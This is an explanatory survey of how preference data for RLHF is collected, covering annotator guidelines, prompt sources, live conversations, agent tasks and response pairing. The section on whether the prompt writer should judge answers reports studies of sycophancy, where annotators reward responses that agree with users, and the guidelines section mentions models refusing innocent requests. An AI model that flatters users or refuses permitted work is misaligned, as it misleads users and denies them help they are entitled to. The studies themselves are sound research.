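- **Helpful:** The response does what the user meant, even if the user asked badly. It is clear, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "the president" is the US president. If the request is too confusing, it asks for clarification.
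- **Truthful:** The response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary adds nothing that the source text lacks. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.
- **Harmless:** The response doesn't harm people, property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. It contains no abuse, no bad real-world advice, and no sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

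Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness often conflict. By default, annotators ranked a more truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one. They reversed that order only if the more helpful response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive on a windowsill. Response A explains the light, the watering and where to cut the stems, but adds that basil originated in Italy, which is false. Response B says only that basil needs light and water. B is more truthful, so the default favors it. But A is much more helpful, its error is small and doesn't affect the plant's care, and little is at stake, so the annotator should rank A higher. If the question were about a toddler's fever, the stakes would be too high to meet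 the third condition, and a short, correct answer should rank above a thorough one with a small error.

When two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, the annotator gives the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the end user, or marks a tie if that is unclear. For borderline cases, OpenAI had annotators ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task.

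Annotators still have to judge what counts as "much more" helpful or "slightly" less truthful, and someone who objects to any false statement could reasonably choose B. They can also draw on their own taste when answering the test question, although the page of instructions before it describes OpenAI's preferences.

When annotators labeled the training data, they put helpfulness first. Under that order, the thorough answer about the fever would probably have won too. Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what they really cared about. Doing the same in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out how refusals should vary between applications or how to stop the model from refusing innocent requests. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones annotators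 used to judge the resulting assistant. The published excerpt gives the evaluation priorities, not the ones InstructGPT was trained on.

Chalkidis found that developers rarely say how their criteria rank when they conflict, and the known examples differ. For Llama 2, Meta told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. The vendor Mercor offers its customers a sample document, *Example RLHF guidelines*, in which annotators rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and write down any trade-off they made.

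### Anthropic's lighter instructions

Bai and colleagues largely let their annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test training methods rather than define those words. In one task, annotators asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, so they never had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice. The researchers made that trade-off when they decided how to mix the two datasets for training.

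For the helpfulness task, Anthropic limited annotators' freedom with some firm rules on a linked page of expanded instructions. It told annotators never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics, or a claim by the model to have looked something up. The model should be polite and friendly, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. If both responses had serious problems, annotators should choose a button near the middle of the scale, to avoid teaching the model either fault. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack.

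One example on the page concerned the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quoted $317 for October 8 was "terrible", because the model had no access to prices. A response that admitted this but estimated a few hundred dollars was better than one that declined. However, the estimate was based on a distance of roughly 2,000 miles, and the cities are only a little over 700 miles apart. Annotators were supposed to be suspicious of specific claims, but this example of a good answer included a wrong one. Researchers make the same kind of mistake as annotators, and an error in the guidelines can affect every annotator's labels.

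### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave names to the two approaches. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply the developer's standard, and descriptive guidelines ask them for their own view. To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, with different instructions:

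| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa, like alpha, corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0.20 implies that the first group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because roughly four in five of its labels were the same.

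People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. So asking about "criteria" made little difference until the researchers spelled them out. This is good evidence that detailed guidelines can make people consistent, though they may all be applying a bad rule. The gain may be smaller for preference data. InstructGPT's annotators had detailed instructions and still agreed only 72.6% of the time, perhaps because two responses to the same prompt can be almost equally good.

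Developers can use descriptive labels like survey responses to find which items divide people, model the views of different groups, or estimate how acceptable a model's behavior would be to its users. These labels are a poor basis for training a model to follow one fixed policy. They are also expensive, because a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts. Taking a majority vote discards the minority views that the developer paid to collect. Without a correct answer, it is also hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

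Prescriptive labels suit a developer that wants one policy applied consistently. Disagreement between annotators then suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. If the developer publishes the policy, outsiders can also read and object to it. But these labels can't show what the annotators or the public believe, since the annotators were supposed to set their own views aside. They never set them aside completely, because no guidelines cover every case.

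Röttger and colleagues warn against data that falls between the two because it contains too much personal opinion to encode a policy and is too unstructured to work as a survey. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons come close to this. Annotators used their own sense of "helpful", but each choice in a live conversation usually came from one person, so the data can't show how opinion was divided on any particular pair. This mattered little for testing training methods, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of what people want from an assistant. Annotators for Community Alignment, a later dataset from several countries, were explicitly asked for their personal opinions.

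### Whose judgment a label records

A developer also has to decide how much weight to give an annotator's view when it differs from the developer's own, for example when three of five annotators call a joke about a religion offensive and the developer disagrees. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

- **Extension:** The annotators stand in for the developer, which lacks the time to judge every case. If the developer thinks the joke is fine, it can overrule the three who objected.
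- **Evidence:** The annotators know something the developer doesn't, in this case how people react to such jokes. The developer should take their answers into account even if it disagrees.
- **Authority:** The annotators represent the public and have a right to decide. Their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not a correct answer exists.

Coyne argues that each role requires a different way of collecting data. Evidence about facts also needs different treatment from evidence about a community's views. In the table below, gold items are those whose correct label the developer has already decided.

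| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold items and agreement between annotators | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
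| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement | The share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

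Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority over a developer, but thinks a random, representative group might have some if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. Neither InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors nor Anthropic's few prolific annotators were such a group.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, which fits the way OpenAI screened and instructed its annotators. But he finds two inconsistencies. OpenAI tested candidates on flagging sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they understood, which suggests it wanted evidence. It also told annotators to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. He thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

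The first criticism is only partly right. OpenAI scored the flagging test against its researchers' own labels, as extension requires. It sought outside knowledge only with the question about groups, and Coyne accepts that a developer may prefer to follow a community's standard, in which case he says it should recruit people who know that standard.

The second criticism is stronger, although the sentence Coyne quotes came with definitions and a rule for trade-offs. The test question about a customer assistant leaves it unclear whose taste should decide. It is harder to show that this ambiguity caused disagreement, because InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about as often as OpenAI's researchers had when judging summaries, and those researchers presumably knew what they wanted. Coyne himself calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators' judgments.

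Coyne advises developers to separate the questions they usually combine. The developer can set the assistant's tone, since that is largely its own business. People with medical knowledge should check a dosage, and a representative group should say what is offensive. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, he favors giving the public real authority. Separate collections would cost more, and someone would still have to decide what to do when a response did well on one question and badly on another. But separating the questions makes it harder for a company to present its own policy as the public's choice. Coyne worries that a developer could claim to defer to its annotators while keeping control through the guidelines, and so appear less responsible for what its model does.

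### How guidelines change

Developers rarely get guidelines right the first time. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which a developer first tests its annotators, then refines the guidelines over one or more rounds of discussion about edge cases. Under the prescriptive approach, the guidelines should then stay fixed while the annotators label the main dataset.

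Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI repeatedly revised InstructGPT's annotation instructions, both to fix confusing or inconsistent instructions and as they worked out what they wanted to measure. They first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how a customer would use the text. They replaced the question with ones about more specific problems, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Because the questions changed during the project, some prompts have no answers to some of them.

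Revising instructions can also leave contradictions in them. In another set of InstructGPT instructions, for rating toxic text, OpenAI asked annotators to score from 0 to 2 how plausibly a response continued a sentence, but a few lines later it defined the scores 1, 4 and 7. Further down, it treated 2 as the score for a plausible continuation, which would be close to the bottom of a seven-point scale. Most likely, someone changed the scale and missed some of the references to it. An annotator who followed these instructions carefully could still give a good response the wrong score.

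Labels made under old rules are a bigger problem. If a developer decides after 10,000 comparisons that annotators have been too generous to answers that hedge, it can pay to have them all redone ($50,000 at $5 each), discard them, or train on a mixture of old and new labels that reward opposite behavior. An ordinary label doesn't record which rule the annotator applied, so the developer can't easily pick out the labels that need changing.

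Ruggeri and colleagues tested a way to keep that record. Annotators choose the guideline that applies to an item, without seeing the final categories, and the developer converts their choices into labels afterward. If the categories change, the developer can update the conversion without anyone rereading the items. If a guideline itself changes, the developer can at least find the items that depended on it.

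Four people tried this on 200 sentences from news articles, with 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labeled the sentences in the ordinary way, and the other pair chose guidelines. Ordinary labeling took about 60 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 150 minutes for choosing guidelines. In the two batches, the pair choosing guidelines reached chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 and 0.58 on the final labels, but only 0.29 and 0.39 on the guidelines, so they often reached the same label for different reasons. The other pair agreed slightly more on the labels (0.54 and 0.62), but said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

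Four people are too few to show how well the method works, but the extra time is an obstacle. If the price rose in proportion to the time, a $5 comparison would cost $12.50. The written explanations in Mercor's sample guidelines serve a similar purpose for preference data by recording why an annotator chose a response. However, a developer would have to search free text to find the affected labels.

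### Leaked guidelines and public specifications

Apple's guidelines, which leaked in 2025, give a rare view of how often a large company changes its rules. Politico obtained a 2024 version and one from March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy*, they came from Transperfect, a vendor where about 200 people in Barcelona evaluated prompts and responses for Apple's AI.

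Particle News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return* summarizes the changes that Politico found in Apple's AI guidelines. The new version had a longer list of sensitive topics, including vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, and more references to Trump. It no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Annotators also had to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

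Apple and Transperfect denied any change of policy, and Transperfect said it had made more than 70 routine updates in a year. The timing fits a political motive but doesn't prove one, because a company that updates its guidelines more than once a week will change something soon after almost any event. The rule about Apple's own reputation is easier to interpret. It protects the company's interests, and an outsider who saw only the finished labels would have trouble detecting it.

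Some developers now publish a description of how their models should behave, which could also serve as guidelines for annotators. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended the document to be used as guidelines by people including "AI trainers" working on RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation it already used for RLHF, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. This shows a link between the Model Spec and annotators' instructions, but not that annotators now work from the Model Spec itself.

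Anyone may reuse OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Its overview is written mainly for human readers, but the rest consists of direct instructions to the model, and an annotator's job is to compare answers. The 2024 version told the model to be "thorough but efficient", which is reasonable advice for writing one answer, but an annotator choosing between a thorough answer and an efficient one needs to know which quality matters more.

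## Prompts and live conversations

Prompts determine the situations in which a model learns what people prefer. Lambert writes that they dictate the topics it trains on. Annotators can apply a guideline about medical advice, for example, only if some of the prompts ask for medical advice. A developer needs prompts for both the comparisons that train the reward model and the assistant's reinforcement learning. If no comparison involves a question about a lease, the reward model has to predict how people would judge an answer about one from comparisons on other subjects.

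A small set of suitable prompts can train a better model than a huge set of unsuitable ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 example answers, mostly to requests that contractors had made up. They also trained versions on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples each. On real customers' prompts, the FLAN version beat the model trained on 13,000 examples only 30% of the time, and the T0 version 27%. The public collections were largely classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests. The example answers also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

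### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

OpenAI began with a shortage of suitable prompts. GPT-3's customers tended to write the beginning of a text for the model to continue, such as a list of ideas for indie films with the next line left blank. They rarely gave it instructions. To train the first InstructGPT model, contractors wrote three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** Any task the contractor could think of, as long as the tasks varied.
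- **Few-shot:** An instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labeled positive or negative.
- **User-based:** A task based on what people applying to use OpenAI's service had said they wanted it for. Another contractor first reduced the applications to vague descriptions, to keep the applicants anonymous.

Customers got the resulting model in early 2021, and most prompts came from them after that. OpenAI took these prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where it notified users that it might train on what they typed. It didn't use prompts from customers' finished products because getting consent there was harder.

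Ouyang and colleagues then filtered the prompts, keeping any with personal information out of the training set. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening passage, since a company might paste in the same template hundreds of times and change only the product name. They also took at most about 200 prompts from any organization, and didn't split an organization's prompts between the training and test sets. The average customer in the reward model's training set supplied about five prompts, so the cap probably affected just a few heavy users.

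Of the customers' prompts, 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, 11% were requests to rewrite or summarize text, and 8% were chat. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Contractors wrote a fifth of the prompts used for the reward model, but the reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts.

The Playground attracted people trying out a new technology, and what people want from an assistant has changed since. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of consumer conversations by mid-2025 were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at about 29% and reports that information seeking had grown from 14% to 24%. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* reports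 that editing or critiquing the user's own text made up 10.6% of messages and programming only 4.2%. The categories differ from InstructGPT's, but a developer that reused the 2021 mix of prompts would probably collect too many comparisons on writing from scratch and too few on advice.

### Chat logs, specialists and models

Public chat logs are a cheap source of real requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from two of them. ShareGPT holds about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share before April 2023, and WildChat holds a million, the latest from April 2024. The researchers sampled WildChat by topic and difficulty, and reserved 22% of the dataset for code, 12% for science and mathematics, and 20% for languages other than English. The share for code is about five times the share of programming in ChatGPT messages, which makes sense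 if the aim is to improve the model where it is weak.

Logged prompts also reflect what users expected models to be able to do at the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that users in early 2023 kept their questions in other languages simple because models handled those languages badly. The annotators of these prompts saw smaller differences between responses, but they also worked for a different vendor, which could explain the result. The researchers also removed potentially unsafe prompts, so a model can learn little from the dataset about handling dangerous requests.

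A company with its own product can use newer logs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, says the company may train on chats and coding sessions if the user sends feedback on them or otherwise allows it. It may also train on data from employees' use of internal versions of the model. People who press a feedback button are probably more pleased or more annoyed than most, and Anthropic's staff presumably write more code than the public does. The summary lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning without giving amounts. The model's system card adds only that Anthropic still engages workers through data platforms to select preferred responses.

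Prompts written to order can cover what a log of user conversations misses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta listed the mathematical skills its model lacked and asked people for questions that used them. Annotators also wrote system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts. In one, the model had to plan meals for a family of seven, reuse leftovers, keep weekday meals quick and limit costs except on special occasions. The annotator then talked to the model to check that it kept following the instructions. Prompts like these over-represent difficulties the developer already knows about, and they can't show how often real users would run into those difficulties.

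Language models can write any number of prompts, but the prompts tend to be bland or repetitive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 1,146 English prompts that a Llama model wrote and professional translators put into four other languages. Many drafts were too generic, so the researchers had the model add details, turning a request about "company culture" into one about a chain of luxury hair salons. They also told it to avoid health, politics, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, some of the subjects on which people's values differ most.

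Annotators for Community Alignment first judged responses to the prepared prompts, then wrote their own prompts about something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. Having many people judge responses to the same prepared prompt shows how their opinions divide, and 2,582 of these prompts had at least ten annotators each. The annotators' own prompts cover real concerns, including the politics that the model had to avoid, but usually only one person judges the responses to each.

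In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had three language models invent situations in which an AI agent might reveal private information, such as by putting too much in an email. All three models wrote far too many about health, so the researchers added a healthcare filter and capped each subject area at 25% of the dataset. They also kept only situations in which an agent leaked information. This focuses annotators' time on failures, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

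### How a live conversation works

With any of these sources, the annotator can judge a prompt that someone else wrote. Bai and colleagues instead had workers write prompts and judge the responses in one continuous conversation:

1. The worker writes a message asking for help with any task that needs only text.
2. The interface shows two responses.
3. The worker picks the more helpful and honest one (or, in a separate task meant to expose bad behavior, the more harmful one).
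4. The chosen response joins the conversation, the other disappears, and the worker writes the next message.

In a live conversation, the worker's choice between two responses determines what the model must respond to next. Suppose a worker asks for a speech for their sister's wedding. Response A is a complete but generic speech, and response B asks what the sister is like. If the worker picks B, their next message might be a story about a disastrous camping trip. If they pick A, it might be a complaint that the speech could be about anyone. Only the chosen conversation continues, so the data doesn't show how the other would have gone.

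A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Meta used a similar procedure and, according to *Llama 2* (2023), collected more multi-turn conversations in later batches to make the data more complex.

Live collection captures follow-up questions about the current model's answers, which old logs don't contain. But the workers are doing a job and may not need the help they ask for. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and think this may have pushed their most experienced workers toward esoteric subjects. The mix of prompts also depends on which tasks the developer offers. About 27% of Anthropic's comparisons came from workers trying to provoke harmful responses, surely a much higher share than in ordinary use.

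In the helpfulness task, conversations also tended to improve as they went on, because the worker always continued from the better response. The data therefore has relatively few cases in which the assistant has to recover from a bad answer.

### Turning one conversation into several examples

Before training, the developer usually splits a conversation into one example per choice. If the worker picks B, A, A and B over four turns, the result is:

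| Example | What comes before the responses | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 1 | B1 | A1 |
| 2 | Message 1, B1, message 2 | A2 | B2 |
| 3 | Everything in example 2's context, A2, message 3 | A3 | B3 |
| 4 | Everything in example 3's context, A3, message 4 | B4 | A4 |

Developers turn a conversation with ten turns into ten examples. In each example, the earlier turns serve only as context, and the model learns from the two responses at the end. Lambert warns that developers have to do this carefully to avoid biasing the data. Workers and subjects with longer conversations count for more unless the developer limits or reweights them.

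The four examples are also worth less than four from separate conversations. They share a subject and one person's taste, and message 1 appears in all of them. If the worker chose B1 by mistake, the other three examples build on that mistake. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of comparisons, m is the number per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between comparisons in the same conversation. Nobody has published ρ for this kind of data. If ρ were 0.2, Anthropic's 160,000 comparisons at four per conversation would carry about as much information as 100,000 independent ones.

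Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem with rankings. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular responses instead of the general pattern. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so a ranking of nine counted no more than a ranking of four. Similarly, if one turn of a conversation is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the reward model has already seen most of the test example, so its test score will be too high.

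### Should the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers?

People who write their own prompts know what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators usually worked with strangers' prompts, so they had to infer what the customer wanted, or skip the item if the task was very unclear. They marked about 8% of the reward model's prompts as ambiguous. But people judging responses to their own prompts may prefer the ones that agree with them. Lambert asks whether someone else should judge the responses, to avoid rewarding sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. He credits the question to John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper.

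Annotators seem to favor agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets and found more emotional validation and more indirect language in the preferred responses, but no difference in whether responses accepted the user's framing of the problem. A small part of this result doesn't reflect human preferences, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for 99 of the requests.

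Validation is often the right response, however, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below show how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

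| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Paid workers, on their own prompts | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators, on prepared prompts and their own | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter, since much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right.

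These results don't settle Schulman's question. The datasets differ in their annotators, instructions, subjects and responses, so the low figure for Community Alignment could have several causes. Anthropic's workers also wrote their own prompts, yet they showed little preference for responses that agreed with bad moral claims. A personal stake in the answer may matter more than having written the question. A direct test would compare the writers' judgments with strangers' judgments of the same pairs.

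Live conversation is awkward when one person writes the messages and another chooses the responses, because the writer would have to wait after every message for the other person to read the conversation and choose. Lambert considers this impractical, partly because the developer also has to keep the model running throughout.

Wang and colleagues avoided the wait by using finished conversations. They kept the user's messages from the logs, had other models write new versions of the assistant's earlier replies, and asked three to five annotators to compare two responses to only the last message. This gives several independent opinions on each pair, but the user's messages may not fit the new replies. For example, "make the second one shorter" may refer to a list that the new reply doesn't contain.

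### Long conversations and tools

Judging one turn at a time also has a weakness, because the better reply now may lead to a worse conversation later. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) simulated conversations about emotional support and charity donations, and ranked replies by how those conversations turned out. Two annotators then judged 160 pairs for each task. Where they disagreed with the simulation, they had often called the pair a tie, perhaps because they couldn't foresee what would follow. *InterMT* (2025) collected 32,459 judgments on single turns and whole conversations. To get enough long conversations, it used an AI agent to develop them from starting questions, so the later user messages may be less realistic than those in a live conversation.

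*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes having people read very long inputs as largely impractical, so Meta relied mainly on synthetic examples instead of human labels for them. Its preference training used only short contexts, which did not harm the model's performance on long ones.

Meta changed the live procedure for models that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A model may search, read the results and search again before it answers, so annotators compared two versions of each message instead of waiting for the final answer. If both versions had major problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from there. Annotators couldn't change what the tool returned. Meta started with single requests and moved on to tasks with several steps as the model improved.

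### Tasks done by agents

Realistic tasks for agents, which may take dozens of actions on a user's behalf, are harder to find than chat prompts. One source is programmers' session logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions, including the agents' file edits and commands, from developers who had opted in to public logging. These developers are early adopters working in public, so their sessions may not represent work on private code, such as a bank's. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined some of these sessions with others from public repositories, for a total of 20,574.

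Such logs contain only one attempt at each request, so a developer has to run the task again to get a comparison. Copilot Arena avoids this by showing programmers two suggestions inside their code editor. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the median context was about twice as long for these suggestions as for coding questions in a chat, and more than three times as long for requests to edit code.

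The developer then has to decide how much of the agent's work to show. Tamber and colleagues' annotators read a short story about the situation, the user's instruction and two possible final actions, but not the emails, calendar entries and stored memories the agent had drawn on. They agreed 78% of the time on which action was better. But they judged whether an action left out something relevant largely by looking at what the other one included, so they could easily miss a fact that both had left out.

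Labeling takes much longer when annotators are shown everything the agent did. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each recorded computer task, and the labeling and checking took roughly 800 hours. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a vendor's annotators labeled each step of recorded attempts at 305 tasks, some of which involved four or more applications. The vendor had removed tasks with unclear goals, and it assigned tasks involving code to technical staff. In both projects, people judged finished recordings, so they could not influence what the agent did.

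In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers compared pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents, taking an average of 68 minutes per pair. At $95 an hour, the average rate reported for Mercor, each comparison would cost about $108, roughly the price of 21 of the ten-minute chat comparisons at $5 each.

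## Choosing the responses to compare

Annotators can express a preference only between the responses they are shown. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both responses are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious one still has to pick, perhaps choosing the shorter, and the dataset records a preference for brevity. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset.

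### Ways to produce a pair

The simplest way to get two responses is to run one model twice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always picked the most likely token, the two responses would be identical, so developers have it pick at random among likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled from the five most likely tokens when collecting comparisons, but always used the most likely token when testing the resulting model.

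Two responses usually differ more if they come from different models than if they come from the same one. For *Llama 2*, Meta sampled the two responses from different variants of its model and also varied the temperature. Anthropic's 2022 interface showed either two responses from one model or one from each of two models. The comparisons between models also let the researchers see which model people preferred.

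Annotators can read only a few responses per prompt, but a developer can generate many more and choose which to show. The developer must also decide how far apart in quality the responses should be. When one response is plainly worse, annotators label the pair reliably, but the label may only confirm what the reward model already predicts. Comparing two equally good responses tests finer distinctions, but annotators may choose between them almost at random.

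### Why developers use their own model's responses

Most developers want on-policy data, because reward models lose accuracy as the assistant's responses change. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons with its latest model before each round of training for *Llama 2*.

Lambert's *Preference Data* cites an experiment from *RewardBench 2* (2025) as support for this practice. The researchers used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train the same assistant, Tulu 3 8B. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand, and most decent reward models raised that to about 60. The gain was much smaller when the reward model had started from a different model than the assistant or had learned from different prompts. Some of the reward models that did poorly had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though it shares a pretrained model with Tulu. This is indirect evidence for on-policy data, because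 the researchers varied the reward model's origin and prompts but didn't separately test the effect of where the responses came from.

*CroCo* tests more directly whether the responses that did little for EuroLLM-9B were good enough to learn from. They came from a smaller model, aya-3B. The same procedure improved aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings when aya-3B used its own responses, so its responses were good enough, at least for the model that wrote them.

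A programming experiment had mixed results. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a DeepSeek model on its own attempts at a set of problems, then on a Qwen model's attempts at the same problems. With Qwen's attempts, the share of problems solved fell from 12.2% to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, but rose slightly on two easier benchmarks. BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 problems, so the drop there amounts to one problem. The labels came from automated tests of the code rather than from people.

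On-policy data seems to help, but this evidence doesn't mean developers should discard other data. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' responses in its training mix and saw no harm from them.

### Anthropic's three rounds

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness comparisons in three rounds, each with better responses than the one before. The last column shows how often their final reward model, trained on data from all three rounds, predicted people's choices in held-out comparisons.

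| Round | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The first assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-k | The same assistant, with a reward model choosing the best of k attempts | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF-trained assistants, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

In the second round, the assistant usually wrote 16 responses (k = 16), and a reward model trained on the base data picked the one to show. This improved the responses without further training the assistant, but it was slow, so Anthropic raised workers' pay to make up for the waiting.

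The reward models became less reliable at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a shortage of very good responses in the data. An assistant trained to earn high scores writes such responses, so in the third round they used it to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the assistant. The fall in accuracy from 74% to 67% suggests the new pairs were harder to tell apart.

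RLHF also tends to make a model's responses more alike. To keep some variety, the researchers put several versions of the assistant into the interface at once.

They then tested whether comparisons from the later rounds were more useful than the same number of additional base comparisons. They trained one assistant on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same total drawn equally from the three rounds, about 15,000 from each. All other settings were the same, and workers clearly preferred the second assistant. The later comparisons were therefore more useful, but the test doesn't show whether this was because the responses were better or because they were closer to what the assistant would write. The workers may also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved during the project.

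### When both responses are good

Meta collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Over that time, annotators rated one response "significantly better" less and less often, and the share they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. Meta attributes this to improvements in the model, which left annotators choosing between two good responses. Meta had also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, which may have made some of the later choices harder.

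Near-ties are hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice for 80.7% of helpfulness pairs in which the annotator rated one response "significantly better", but for only 54.7% of pairs with the weakest preference rating, barely above chance.

This raises the cost of each useful label. Meta charted the trend without giving percentages, but if comparisons cost $5 each and clear preferences fell from 40% of labels to 20%, each clear preference would cost $25 instead of $12.50. Llama 2's responses also grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. If the price of a comparison rose in proportion, to about $8.10, each clear preference would cost about $41, more than three times the original cost.

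How much of this money is wasted depends on what the developer does with near-ties. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference, so it wasted what it had paid for them. Meta kept its near-ties, which in large numbers can at least train a reward model to give similar responses similar scores. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes filtering the responses before annotators see them, to save human labor.

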